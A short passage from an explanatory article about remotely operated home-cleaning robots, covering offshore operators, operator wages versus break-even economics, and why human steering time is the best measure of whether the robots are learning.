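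Some remote operators will work from other countries. The Los Angeles Times reports that Gatsby, another cleaning service in San Francisco, has cleaned a US home with an operator in Mexico. Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen expects that hundreds of operators will first learn where robots fail, and that companies can then move the work to cheaper places.

Lower wages would also reduce the pressure to make robots more independent. In the example of the $30 cleaning, a company with one operator per robot breaks even if the operator costs $20 an hour and makes $10 an hour if the operator costs $10. At the lower wage, it could grow for years with robots that have learned very little. A low price or a large fleet is therefore poor evidence that home robots are learning. The number of minutes of human steering per hour of cleaning would be much better evidence.
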